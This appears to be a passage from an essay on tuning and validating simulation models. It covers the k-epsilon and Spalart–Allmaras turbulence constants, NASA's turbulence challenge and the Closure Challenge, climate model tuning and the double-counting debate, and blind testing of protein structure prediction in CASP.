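Suppose a modeller now lowers $C_2$ to 1.80 to match the wind-tunnel experiments better, which gives $n = 1.25$. The same formula then gives $\kappa \approx 0.37$, and the predicted speed gradient near every wall becomes 15% steeper. Raising $\sigma_\varepsilon$ to 1.73 would restore the old $\kappa$, but it would also change the predicted spread of turbulence in jets and wakes, so improving the fit to one flow can easily worsen the fit to another.

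### Where the constants carry over

In *Generalization Limits of Data-Driven Turbulence Models*, Mandler and Weigand (2024) list the flows that modellers have traditionally used for calibration: decaying turbulence, the law of the wall, layers of fast and slow air mixing away from any wall, and the edge of a turbulent region advancing into calm air. George Huang, a turbulence modeller at Wright State University, calls such flows anchor points, though none of them closely resembles the flow around an aircraft.

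These models carry over because much of the flow around an aircraft is a boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface. Spalart (2023), in *An Old-Fashioned Framework for Machine Learning in Turbulence Modeling*, explains that a single Reynolds stress dominates in boundary layers, and the calibration has already made that stress about right. Philippe Spalart, who co-created the Spalart–Allmaras model, one of the two most widely used in aerospace, says he based it on a handful of facts about turbulence. As long as the air stays attached, meaning it follows the surface, a new wing resembles the flat plate in this respect.

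The match comes partly from errors cancelling, as with the density functionals that gave good energies from bad densities. In the region where the law of the wall holds, these models give the right viscosity $\nu_t$ but the wrong $k$. The formula above makes $k$ constant there, whereas in detailed simulations it changes with distance from the wall. Spalart describes this as a limit built into the whole family of models. The error in $k$ does little harm in a boundary layer, where only $\nu_t$ matters to the average flow.

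A flow separates when the pressure rises so steeply along a surface that the air next to it slows down, reverses and leaves the surface. It may reattach further along, enclosing a bubble of recirculating air. The eddies above the bubble carry much more momentum than most RANS models predict, so the computed bubble is too long. On a standard test shape, a smooth hump on a flat wall, experimenters measured reattachment at about 1.1 hump lengths from the leading edge, but standard models often put it between 1.2 and 1.3. Mandler and Weigand conclude that separated boundary layers seem to need different constants from the calibration flows. The k-epsilon model is especially weak in separated flows. Spalart says that repeated attempts to repair it have failed, and that nobody has explained from first principles why rival models do better.

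### NASA's test of one model on five flows

Since the 2010s, many groups have used machine learning to correct RANS models with data from detailed simulations. They typically reported good results on flows similar to the training flows. In July 2022, NASA held a symposium in Suffolk, Virginia, that included a Collaborative Testing Challenge, the first of its kind for these methods. Each entrant had to use a single turbulence model, preferably a data-driven one, on five kinds of flow the organisers specified in advance: a flat plate, a channel, a round jet, the wall-mounted hump and an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) at several angles. Eight groups signed up and seven submitted results, one of them with two versions.

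Most entries reproduced the law of the wall on the flat plate and in the channel, but their results for the hump varied. Five results put reattachment before 1.2 hump lengths, which is better than standard models usually do, but two of the five put it well before the measured 1.1. The entries disagreed even on the flat wall upstream of the hump, where the flow was still simple. None matched the measured Reynolds stress particularly well.

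The entries' predictions varied even more for the airfoil. At 18 degrees, the steepest angle, the unmodified Spalart–Allmaras model predicts that the air separates 62% of the way along the upper surface. The entries ranged from 26% to no separation. Nobody has measured surface friction at that angle, so we don't know which entry was right. Five entries gave reasonable curves of lift against angle, although they tended to overestimate the maximum lift.

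Some models did well on one flow and poorly on another. *Collaborative Testing Challenge Plots of Collective Results* (Rumsey, 2022), the slides that accompanied the results, shows how each entrant did. Soufiane Cherroud's blend of separately trained models was among the closest to the jet measurements, but it predicted reattachment too early behind the hump and very low lift on the airfoil. Eric Parish's neural networks also did well on the jet and matched the measured speeds near reattachment on the hump, but they departed from the law of the wall on the flat plate. One of Yuan Fang's two versions was close to the data for much of the jet and predicted the reattachment point most accurately. In one of the hump comparisons, the unmodified Spalart–Allmaras model and Yuanwei Bin's cautious revision of it looked best.

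The organisers intended the challenge as a friendly exercise and declared no winners or losers. It was a lenient test of prediction because the entrants knew the five flows and could look up the measurements. Good results would therefore have been weak evidence about new flows. The poor results are more informative, since entrants struggled to fit five fairly simple flows at once even with the answers available. Parish had trained his networks on other flows, so his results are closer to a real prediction.

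### Keeping the anchor flows fixed

Spalart and Huang both argue that no correction should make a model's predictions of the anchor flows worse. Spalart's reason is that an airliner coming in to land has long boundary layers, wakes, vortices, corners, cavities and separated regions all at once, and one turbulence model has to give decent answers in all of them. The flat-plate boundary layer matters most, since its thickness influences where the air separates further downstream. Huang wants machine-learning methods to reproduce the anchor flows every time. His "Grand Challenge" for them is to rediscover the law of the wall from data alone.

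Spalart used his own turbulence model to show how little a large dataset may cover. One function in the model takes an input $r$ that can range from zero to infinity. A colleague used simulations of channel flow to work out what values the function should have, but the usable data covered only $r$ between about 0.4 and 0.85. A neural network fitted to those data would be unpredictable outside that range.

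Fitting a model to data may also not reveal that it lacks a necessary property. For example, a strip of turbulent air in still surroundings should widen as it fades. In the Spalart–Allmaras model and the older Baldwin–Barth model, it widens only if $3 + 2c_{b2}$ is positive, where $c_{b2}$ is one of the model's constants. Spalart–Allmaras sets $c_{b2} \approx 0.62$, which gives 4.2. Baldwin–Barth sets it to −2, which gives −1, so the strip shrinks until it vanishes. A coarse computing grid can hide this defect, so a model that has it can still match data. Spalart therefore wants modellers to check such behaviour mathematically before they rely on a fit.

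Bin and Huang turned the argument into a method. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained re-calibration of Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes models*, looked for changes to the Spalart–Allmaras model that leave the law of the wall alone. One condition is

$$c_{w1} = \frac{c_{b1}}{\kappa^2} + \frac{1 + c_{b2}}{\sigma}$$

where $c_{b1}$ controls how fast turbulence grows, $c_{w1}$ how strongly a nearby wall destroys it, and $\sigma$ how it spreads. Someone who raises $c_{b1}$ from its standard 0.1355 to 0.24 must also raise $c_{w1}$ from 3.24 to 3.86, if the last term keeps its usual value of 2.43. This is the same kind of repair as raising $\sigma_\varepsilon$ in the k-epsilon example. Bin and colleagues also readjusted several functions in the model, which left four constants free to tune. Two of them affect jets and wakes, and two affect separated flow.

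They first varied the four constants at random and computed the flow in a channel. The speeds stayed on the correct curve, whereas the same kind of variation without the constraints produced large errors. They then tuned the free constants to four difficult problems: jets, a stalling airfoil, the hump, and a long rounded body at an angle to the flow. The fit improved in each, but the tuned value of $c_{b1}$ was 0.24 for the jets, 0.058 for the airfoil, 0.217 for the hump and 0.056 for the rounded body. No single setting solved all four problems, so the result is closer to a set of specialised models that share a core.

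When Bin and colleagues applied the constants tuned on the hump to a backward-facing step, the airfoil and the rounded body, the predictions did not get seriously worse. This is stronger evidence that the tuning is safe than that it is accurate, since the aim was to do about as well as the original model. They also tuned the model to the airfoil's lift at only two angles, 8 and 14 degrees, and it predicted the lift at other angles, including the onset of stall near 12 degrees. This is a harder test than reproducing the tuning data, but it helped that the two angles lay on either side of the stall.

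### The case for specialised models

Some participants at the NASA symposium pointed out that many engineers already use special models for particular classes of flow, because they want the best available answer for their own application. GEKO, a commercial model that Florian Menter developed for the software company Ansys, is built for this. It has six adjustable settings, none of which changes the flat-plate boundary layer. A wind-turbine engineer can make the simulated air separate earlier, and a car designer can choose different settings.

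Spalart calls GEKO a major challenge to the principle of universality. He approves of the protected boundary layer but thinks that asking users to choose settings region by region is very unattractive in industry. Users have to know in advance which kinds of flow will appear, and for a new design that may be what they are running the simulation to find out. The objection is weaker for a company that makes minor changes to the same turbine blade every year, because its new cases resemble the old ones and it has measurements from earlier blades to check against. Using a specialised model tuned on something else is much riskier for an unfamiliar shape.

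### Why learned corrections fail on new flows

McConkey, Yee and Lien (2022), in *On the generalizability of machine-learning-assisted anisotropy mappings for predictive turbulence modelling*, compared how well models predict a new version of a familiar flow and a new kind of flow. They trained three types of machine-learning model to predict coefficients in a formula for the Reynolds stress. The data covered five kinds of flow: a channel with repeating hills, bumps on a wall, a channel that narrows and widens, a square duct, and a curved step. They held out one example of each kind for testing.

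The method McConkey and his co-authors recommend, which combines many decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.00003 on a new hill after training on other hills. On a bump, the error was 0.0011, about 36 times as large. This somewhat overstates the gap, because that hill was easier than most. The error on the bump was about ten times the average error on hills left out during tuning. Training on bumps and testing on hills gave a similar result, although both flows separate behind a smooth obstacle and need similar ranges of coefficients. They conclude that machine learning is best suited to specialised models, though they expect more varied training data to narrow the gap. They tested only the predicted coefficients, not flow calculations that used them.

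Mandler and Weigand did run full flow calculations. They trained neural networks to correct a standard model called SST, using a single flow over repeating hills, and then tested the corrected model on flows less and less like that one. It was usually still more accurate than SST when the speed or hill shape changed, although its friction error was 24% higher than SST's on the steepest hills. In a channel with sharp ribs, which resemble the hills, its heat transfer error was 55% lower than SST's. In a plain channel, its friction error was about four times SST's, though still only 3%. For a jet of air hitting a plate, the corrected model's heat transfer error was almost four times SST's.

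The last test was a cooling channel of the kind found inside turbine blades, which combines ribs, a sharp bend and air striking the walls. The corrected model did better than SST along much of the ribbed walls but worse elsewhere, and its overall error was about 60% higher. Mandler and Weigand tried other versions with different training flows, inputs and learning methods. Some came close to SST, but none beat it overall. Mandler and Weigand calculate that even a perfect model could have shown a gain of only about 30%, because the measurements were uncertain by 8%.

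Conditions missing from the training data seem to explain only part of the error on new flows. Charles Hirsch, who described a large European project at the NASA symposium, said that in most of its simulated flows one important quantity stayed close to 0.5, although it can range from 0 to 1. A model trained on such flows must extrapolate to the rest of the range. But when Mandler and Weigand measured how close each point's inputs were to the training inputs, points in the cooling channel were on average as close as those in the training flow itself. Even within the training flow, closeness correlated only weakly with accuracy (about 0.14). A check for unfamiliar inputs alone would therefore have missed much of the error.

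Mandler and Weigand think the main cause is that two flows can look the same locally but need different corrections. The networks receive a few numbers describing the flow at one point, such as how strongly it is stretching and rotating. If the same numbers occur behind a hill and under a jet, but the right coefficient differs, a network trained on hills will give the wrong coefficient under the jet without any warning. Adding jets to the training data makes it learn an average that suits neither flow. Extra inputs could tell the two apart, but they make the model more complex and the flow calculation more likely to become unstable. Mandler and Weigand favour combining several specialised models, each active where it applies, but note that nobody has yet shown that such combinations do better in complex applications.

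The error bars on a learned correction can be unreliable on new flows. Buchanan, Eidi and Dwight (2026), in *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification*, trained a network to predict corrections with error bars on one flow over hills, then tested it on five other flows without retraining. One part of the correction had greatly improved the average speeds on the training flow, but it did not help consistently on the new ones. On a curved step, they tested only the other part, which adjusts the energy of the turbulence. It moved the speeds closer to a detailed simulation, but the error bars were far too narrow. They should have contained the reference value about 95% of the time, but contained it for 40% of the speeds and 7% of the energies in the corrected region. Some of that shortfall comes from the limits of the correction method, which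 the error bars did not cover.

### The Closure Challenge

Most of these studies used their own flows and measures of error, so comparing their results is difficult. In March 2026, McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *The Closure Challenge*, set out a shared benchmark with a permanent leaderboard. It has eight test cases. Four are channels with repeating hills, which differ in the spacing of the hills and the height of the channel. Three are square or rectangular ducts, and the last is the NASA hump. Entrants predict the average velocity at every point of a given grid, and the score is

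$$\text{Score} = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_8}{8}, \qquad E_c = \frac{\sum_i |\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{r}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathbf{r}_i|}$$

For each case $c$, the numerator sums the differences between the predicted velocity $\mathbf{p}_i$ and the reference velocity $\mathbf{r}_i$ over all points $i$. The denominator sums the reference speeds, so fast and slow flows count equally. A score of 0.05 means the predicted velocities are off by about 5% of the average speed.

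Three groups entered the first round. Reissmann, Fang and Sandberg scored 0.0595, Wu and Zhang 0.0624, and Montoya, Oulghelou and Cinnella 0.0779. Each case counts for one eighth of the score, so an extra error of 0.023 on a single case would have swapped the top two. The third group used an existing model without adapting it to the challenge's data, so its lower rank may reflect less relevant training as much as a weaker method. The leaderboard has no entry for an uncorrected RANS model, so it is hard to tell how much any of the three improved on ordinary practice.

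The only strict rule is that nobody may train or validate on the test cases. Entrants choose their own training data and may use close variants of the tests, including other hills from the same published set of 29. McConkey and colleagues say they would have preferred a standard training set, but they left the choice open because each group has its own software and data. The reference data for the tests are public, and entrants can compute their scores before they submit. A group could train on none of the test cases and still use those scores to choose among several versions of its model, much as Mardirossian and Head-Gordon used 2,964 of their energies to choose a density functional.

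A good score on the hills mostly shows that a method can handle new dimensions of a familiar shape. That is useful to know and is one of the organisers' stated aims, but it is the easier kind of generalization in McConkey's 2022 results. The hump could be a harder test for a group that trained only on hills and ducts. But it makes up just one eighth of the score, and it has been a standard test for years, so modellers know well where the air should reattach. A separate score for each case, with a list of the flows used in training, would show more about how a method handles new flows than the overall average does.

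The benchmark also leaves out most of what Spalart and Huang want to protect. It has no flat plate, jet or airfoil, and it scores velocities without directly scoring friction or the point of reattachment. A model could therefore rank higher on the leaderboard while getting worse at the flat-plate boundary layer. The organisers plan to add three-dimensional flows, including a simplified car and the junction between a wing and an aircraft's body, and have already published data for them.

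## Climate models tuned to the past record

A climate model computes the movement of air and water over the whole planet, usually for a century or more. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide. Most clouds are smaller than that, so modellers represent their average effect with approximate formulas and tune the constants, much as engineers do for turbulence. They want to predict the climate of the coming decades. Engineers can test a new wing in a wind tunnel, but climate scientists have only one planet and one record of its past temperature, which every climate modeller has already seen. Scientists and philosophers have therefore argued at length about whether data used to tune a simulation model can also be evidence that it is right.

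### What modellers adjust

The sun delivers about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²), averaged over the Earth's surface. The planet sends nearly all of it back to space as reflected sunlight and infrared radiation, and the remaining 0.5 W/m² or so warms the ocean. If a climate model gets this balance wrong by 1 W/m², its global temperature shifts by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m², give or take several watts, so an untuned climate model could easily drift to an unrealistic temperature.

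Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjust parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right. They most often adjusted parameters in the cloud formulas. One typical parameter scales how fast ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, there is less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and also loses more infrared radiation. A modeller simulates a few years with observed sea temperatures, compares the result with satellite measurements, changes the parameter and tries again. Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*, report that tuning one French climate model took more than two years. The team went through 15 versions, each of which took one to five rounds of trial and error.

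Aerosols, small particles that come largely from industry, are the other major uncertainty. They cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and by making clouds brighter and longer-lived. This offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much. In a climate model, the strength of this cooling depends partly on the cloud constants.

Modellers disagree about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. In the 2017 survey, 35% of respondents rated it very important or decisive in development, while 30% would not consider it at all. Even those in the second group know how much warming was observed, and they may stop adjusting a sensitive constant once the simulated warming looks close to the record. This is a mild form of tuning that does not appear in the published description.

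### A right temperature curve from wrong parameters

For a gradual change in climate, the warming is approximately

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa + \alpha}$$

where $F$ is the forcing, the extra energy in W/m² that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet's balance. For each degree of warming, the deep ocean takes up $\kappa$ and the planet loses an extra $\alpha$ to space. A small $\alpha$ means a sensitive climate. The equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, is about $3.7/\alpha$ degrees.

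Suppose greenhouse gases have added 2.7 W/m² and $\kappa$ is 0.7. One climate model has $\alpha = 1.3$ and aerosol cooling of 1.0 W/m², which gives a warming of $1.7/2.0 = 0.85$ degrees. Another has $\alpha = 0.6$ and aerosol cooling of 1.6 W/m², which gives $1.1/1.3$, also 0.85 degrees. Comparing the models with past warming therefore cannot show which is more accurate. If the greenhouse forcing doubles to 5.4 W/m² while aerosol cooling stays the same, the first model predicts 2.2 degrees and the second 2.9.

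In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found signs of this trade-off in a group of real climate models, where the more sensitive ones tended to have a smaller total forcing. The pattern was less clear in the next generation. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, showed how easily the pattern can arise. They made two alternative versions of CM3, a climate model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, using different but plausible cloud constants. All three versions had the right energy balance and almost the same climate for 1981–2000. But CM3 warmed by 0.22 degrees over the twentieth century, one alternative warmed by 0.57 degrees and the other hardly warmed. The observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59 degrees. In a conference abstract on this work, *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, they concluded that simulated twentieth-century warming is "to a large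 degree, tunable".

The version that warmed by 0.57 degrees needed cloud droplets to start turning to rain at a smaller size than observations of real clouds support. A modeller who looked only at the temperature curve would have picked this version, even though its clouds were less realistic.

A team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg openly tuned its climate model to match past warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, explain that after correcting several programming errors, the team found that the model's climate sensitivity had doubled from about 3.5 to about 7 degrees. The older version had already warmed more than the real planet. The team did not want to put the errors back, so it set out to reduce the sensitivity to about 3 degrees.

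The team estimated each new version's sensitivity roughly, overnight, by running the atmosphere alone, raising the sea surface temperature by 4 degrees, and recording the change in the planet's energy balance. Measuring it properly would have taken weeks or months per version. The most effective change was to make small convective clouds mix more with the air around them, which kept low clouds from disappearing as the climate warmed. The final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees and matched the observed warming very well, which was the aim of the tuning.

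Mauritsen and Roeckner also asked whether they could have kept the sensitivity of 7 degrees and offset it with aerosols. In a simple two-layer climate model, the sensitive version warmed about 0.5 degrees too much. Increasing the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² corrected the total warming, but the simulated planet was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. The timing of the warming therefore provides evidence beyond the total. This evidence is not conclusive, because the pattern of ocean warming, which affects how much heat escapes to space, could also offset a high sensitivity in a climate model.

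Tuning a climate model to match the past may not improve its projections much. *A caveat note on tuning in the development of coupled climate models* describes experiments on deliberately altered versions of a simple climate model, in which tuning could improve the match to past climate without bringing the physics closer to the truth or significantly improving projections.

### Can the same data tune and confirm?

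The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stated in its 2013 assessment that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation" (quoted in Steele and Werndl, 2016, *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*). It allowed closely related quantities only as weak tests. Philosophers call this restriction the rule against double-counting. John Worrall has defended a version of it for theories in general. He argues that if scientists use some data to fill in the details of a theory they already accept, the data support those details but add no support for the underlying theory.

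Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reply that the rule does not follow from Bayesian reasoning, which measures support by how probable each hypothesis made the evidence. They treat a climate model with untuned constants as a family of possible settings. Its probability for an observation $E$ is an average over that family,

$$\Pr(E \mid M) = \sum_i \Pr(E \mid M_i)\,\Pr(M_i \mid M)$$

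where $M_i$ is the model with setting $i$ and $\Pr(M_i \mid M)$ is how plausible that setting was before anyone saw $E$. The same calculation shows which settings the data favour, which is calibration, and how well the whole family does against a rival, which is confirmation.

A rigid climate model with nothing to tune might give the observed warming a probability of 0.5. A flexible model might have ten settings, all equally plausible beforehand, of which one gives the observation a probability of 0.5 and the other nine give it 0. Averaged over its settings, the flexible model gives the observation a probability of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. After tuning, it fits as well as the rigid model, but the observation is still ten times as probable under the rigid model as under the flexible one averaged over its settings. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely should now give the rigid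 one a probability of $10/11$, or about 91%.

The data can still support the flexible model against a worse one. If a third model gives the observation a probability of 0.01 at every setting, the data favor the flexible model by five to one, even though the same data were used to choose its setting. Prior evidence can also help the flexible model. If measurements of real clouds had already given the successful setting a probability of 0.6, the flexible model's overall probability would be 0.30, and the rigid model's advantage would shrink to five to three. Steele and Werndl identify both ways a model can gain support, by fitting better on average and by having more plausible settings among those that fit. Their examples use models with equal numbers of free parameters to keep the separate issue of overfitting out of the argument.

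It would be a mistake to tune the flexible model and then treat 0.5 as the probability it gave the data before tuning. The same reasoning applies if the ten settings are ten versions of a grader in an AI evaluation suite, and only one version agrees with human verdicts on the known cases. That agreement is some evidence for the grader's basic design, but less than if the design had allowed only one version.

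Climate scientists use the same data to tune models and to test them. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared simulations that included both natural and human influences on climate with simulations that included only human ones. They used past temperatures both to estimate the aerosol forcing and the climate sensitivity and to compare the two groups. All the best-fitting simulations included natural influences. Steele and Werndl consider both the estimates and the comparison legitimate.

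Their argument supports claims about the future less strongly. Some climate scientists, including David Stainforth, think that a much warmer planet would be so unlike the present one that past data cannot calibrate a forecast of it. If that is right, keeping some past data out of the tuning would not help either. Every existing climate model may also leave out something important. To compare a climate model with "none of the above", a Bayesian would need to know how probable the data are under a theory nobody has written down. Steele and Werndl accept that this can leave overall confidence in a forecast undetermined, even when the data clearly favour one climate model over another.

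### Why prediction may still count for more

In *Calibration, Validation, and Confirmation* (2019), Mathias Frisch also discusses Bayesian approaches but argues that complex simulation models are a special case. He thinks such a model gains more confirmation from successfully predicting data than from being adjusted to fit them, because prediction is a more stringent test.

The Bayesian example suggests one reason to agree. The ten-to-one result depended on knowing that there were ten settings, how plausible each was, and what each predicted. Nobody could do that calculation for the French climate model, with its 15 versions and years of adjustments. Its developers would have to recall how plausible every choice seemed before they looked at any data. A prediction from a finished model is much easier to judge, because its developers fixed the settings before the new data arrived.

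In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different reason to value prediction, the risk of overfitting. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a modeller who used all the available data has fitted the noise in them. If the model then predicts new data correctly, that is evidence that the modeller did not overfit. On this view, a fit to known data may be worth just as much if modellers can show that they guarded against overfitting in another way, such as penalising extra parameters or cross-validation.

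Much of the noise in the climate record is natural variability. Two runs of one climate model with slightly different starting weather can differ by about 0.1 degrees in their warming over a century, and we have only one run of the real climate. A modeller who tunes a model to match the record more closely than that is probably fitting the model to chance variation. In *The Perils of Tweaking*, Epstein and Forber (2012) discuss the same danger in simulations that build large-scale behaviour out of small interacting parts. They accept that adjusting such a simulation to large-scale data can work, but warn that it can reduce predictive accuracy and weaken the simulation's basis in the small-scale theory.

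A model can fail on new cases without being overfitted. The two imaginary climate models that both gave 0.85 degrees of warming had the same number of parameters, and neither was fitting noise. Penalising extra parameters would not separate them, nor would holding out more measurements of the same total warming, because they disagree only when greenhouse gases and aerosols stop rising together. Steele and Werndl seem right that using data twice is not in itself a logical error. But for a simulation model with a long history of adjustment, Frisch's preference for prediction is the safer guide, and the most useful predictions are those on which models that fit the record well disagree.

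### What adjustable parameters do to a theory

Hans Hasse, an engineer, and Johannes Lenhard, a philosopher, find the same difficulty in a field with much firmer theory than cloud physics. Hasse and Lenhard, in *Boon and Bane*, discuss equations of state, which relate the pressure $p$, temperature $T$ and volume per mole $v$ of a fluid. The simplest is the ideal gas law, $pv = RT$. The constant $R$ was once just a number to be measured, but the same value works for every gas at low density, so its success says a lot about the theory. At higher densities the molecules affect one another, and van der Waals allowed for this in 1873 with two adjustable constants:

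$$p = \frac{RT}{v - b} - \frac{a}{v^2}$$

Here $a$ represents attraction between molecules and $b$ repulsion, and both must be fitted to each substance. With them, an equation based on very crude assumptions can describe boiling and condensation in real fluids, which the ideal gas law cannot. Hasse and Lenhard call this the boon of adjustable parameters. However, the fitted $b$ depends heavily on which data the engineer chose, so although it is still called repulsion, it is not a measurement of repulsion.

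The van der Waals equation now has more than 400 variants, and some modern equations of state have 30 or more parameters. Some equations for mixtures give good results after tuning even though they are logically wrong. Their predictions for a pure fluid change if an engineer describes it on paper as a mixture of two identical fluids. Hasse and Lenhard conclude that adjusting parameters hides a model's flaws without removing them. They suggest checking whether a physical model needs more adjustable parameters than a purely mathematical curve that fits equally well. If it does, the theory is probably contributing nothing.

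In *Traveling With TARDIS*, Hasse and Lenhard extend the argument to force fields, the formulas that describe forces between atoms in molecular simulations. A common building block is the Lennard-Jones potential, which gives the energy of two particles at a distance $r$:

$$V(r) = 4\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{12} - \left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{6}\right]$$

The exponent 6, for attraction, comes from quantum theory. Lennard-Jones chose 12 for repulsion mainly because it made calculation easier, and chemists know it describes repulsion poorly. Researchers then fit $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ to measurements of a substance such as argon, and these two numbers can compensate for some of the error from the exponent 12. For a complicated molecule, they add separate terms for stretching, bending, electrical attraction and so on. If they tune these terms together, the best value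 for one depends on the errors in all the others and on the data they used, so another group may not be able to reuse a term on its own, even though the terms look independent.

Lenhard concludes that such parts can no longer be tested separately. A term that works well in one force field may fail in another without being any worse than before, and a wrong term may look right because other terms compensate for its error. The Hamburg team met the same problem when correcting programming errors doubled their climate model's sensitivity. Hourdin and colleagues describe the problem as common in climate modelling, where a better formula for one process often makes the overall match worse because the old constants were compensating for the old formula. The more heavily a team has tuned a climate model, the harder it is to show that a change has improved it.

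In a 2020 paper, Hourdin and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. They first tuned the cloud formulas in a single column of air against very detailed simulations of the same clouds, and ruled out every setting that disagreed too much. They used only the remaining settings in the global tuning, and quickly matched the quality of a version that had taken years of manual work. Testing the cloud formulas separately before adjusting them to the planet's energy balance leaves less room for them to mask errors elsewhere in the model.

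### How old projections turned out

Climate models from the 1970s and 1980s can be tested against later temperature measurements, which they could not have been tuned to match. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with measurements from each projection's publication date until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. Fourteen projections came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the first three IPCC reports. The paper counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero.

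Ten of the 17 passed. Four projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its developers guessed future emissions wrongly, which says little about their physics. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

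Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing from human activity, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 W/m². Suppose a climate model projected 0.6 degrees of warming from 1.5 W/m² of forcing, but the world received only 1.0 W/m² and warmed by 0.4 degrees. The projected warming was 50% too high, but $F_{2\times}\,\Delta T/\Delta F$ is 1.48 degrees per doubling in both cases, so the model simulated the climate's response to forcing correctly.

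With this correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent. One of the three failures was a scenario that James Hansen's group published in 1988, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. The method works badly there because it assumes that forcing and temperature rise together. Another failure, from 1971, used an unusually low climate sensitivity.

A government planning sea defences in 1988 would have needed a forecast of the actual temperature, which depends on emissions, so for that purpose the relevant score is the uncorrected 10 out of 17. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 model. A projection with wide uncertainty can also pass more easily than a precise one.

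Some early climate projections succeeded because their errors cancelled. Several climate models from the 1970s left out the delay caused by the deep ocean, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. Four of these projections still gave about the right temperatures. J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection was the most accurate early one for both temperature and forcing, which RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls somewhat fortuitous. A prediction can't be tuned to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but it can still be right because of luck or compensating errors.

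RealClimate nevertheless concludes that the results should increase confidence that current climate models are right for mostly the right reasons. This is reasonable for the basic response of global temperature to greenhouse gases, which simple and complex models got roughly right over several decades. The conclusion is less well supported for the details of current models, because many of the early projections came from simple energy calculations with few adjustable constants, and nearly all the models in the study are now obsolete. The study also tested only global average temperature, so it provides no direct evidence about rainfall or regional climate.

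## Protein structure methods tested on unpublished structures

Since 1994, biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have tested their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years, laboratories with new structures delay publishing them for a few months while other researchers try to predict them. This test is stricter than NASA's turbulence challenge, where entrants could look up the measurements, and stricter than tests of climate models, where researchers have to wait decades for measurements.

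A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. Developers train and tune their prediction methods on the structures that laboratories have published in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They want to predict the shapes of proteins nobody has measured, including ones that a new drug might bind to.

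### How the contest works

The organisers ask experimenters which structures they expect to finish soon. They publish only each protein's amino acid sequence, and entrants submit predicted structures by a deadline. Once the structures have been measured, independent assessors compare them with the predictions. The rules for the latest round bar assessors from entering the parts of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026). The test is blind because entrants commit to their predictions before they can see the answers. OpenAI did the same when it froze forecasts of its AI models' misbehaviour before inspecting the outcomes.

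For single proteins, the main score is the global distance test (GDT). A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids land close to their true positions. It does this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström of the right place, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the GDT is 85, the average of the four percentages. One badly placed loop lowers the score by only a few points, though it could greatly increase the average distance. The score covers only the backbone, so a prediction can do well even if the side groups, which often touch a drug, point the wrong way.

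### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

In 2018, CASP entrants got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. Two years later, at CASP14, Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of the other entrants, and the median of the best scores for each protein rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organise the contest, write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026) that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, often with accuracy comparable to experiment.

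At CASP14, no contestant had the answers, and other people chose the proteins and the scoring. Many rival groups also attempted the same proteins, so their scores should have jumped too if the set had been unusually easy. If DeepMind had instead announced a score of 90 on proteins it had picked from the public archive, outsiders would have wondered whether the training data contained near copies of those proteins, and whether the developers had checked the score repeatedly and kept the best-scoring version. They might also have suspected DeepMind of dropping awkward cases or choosing a flattering measure.

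### Where the predictions still fail

CASP16, held in 2024, drew 110 research groups and used 101 targets from 56 laboratories. For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants found the correct fold for every target, and the best GDT scores hardly changed from 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now agree with the measurements about as well as experimental error allows. An assessor used the predictions to suggest possible corrections to three of the measured structures. The remaining weak scores came mostly from very large proteins.

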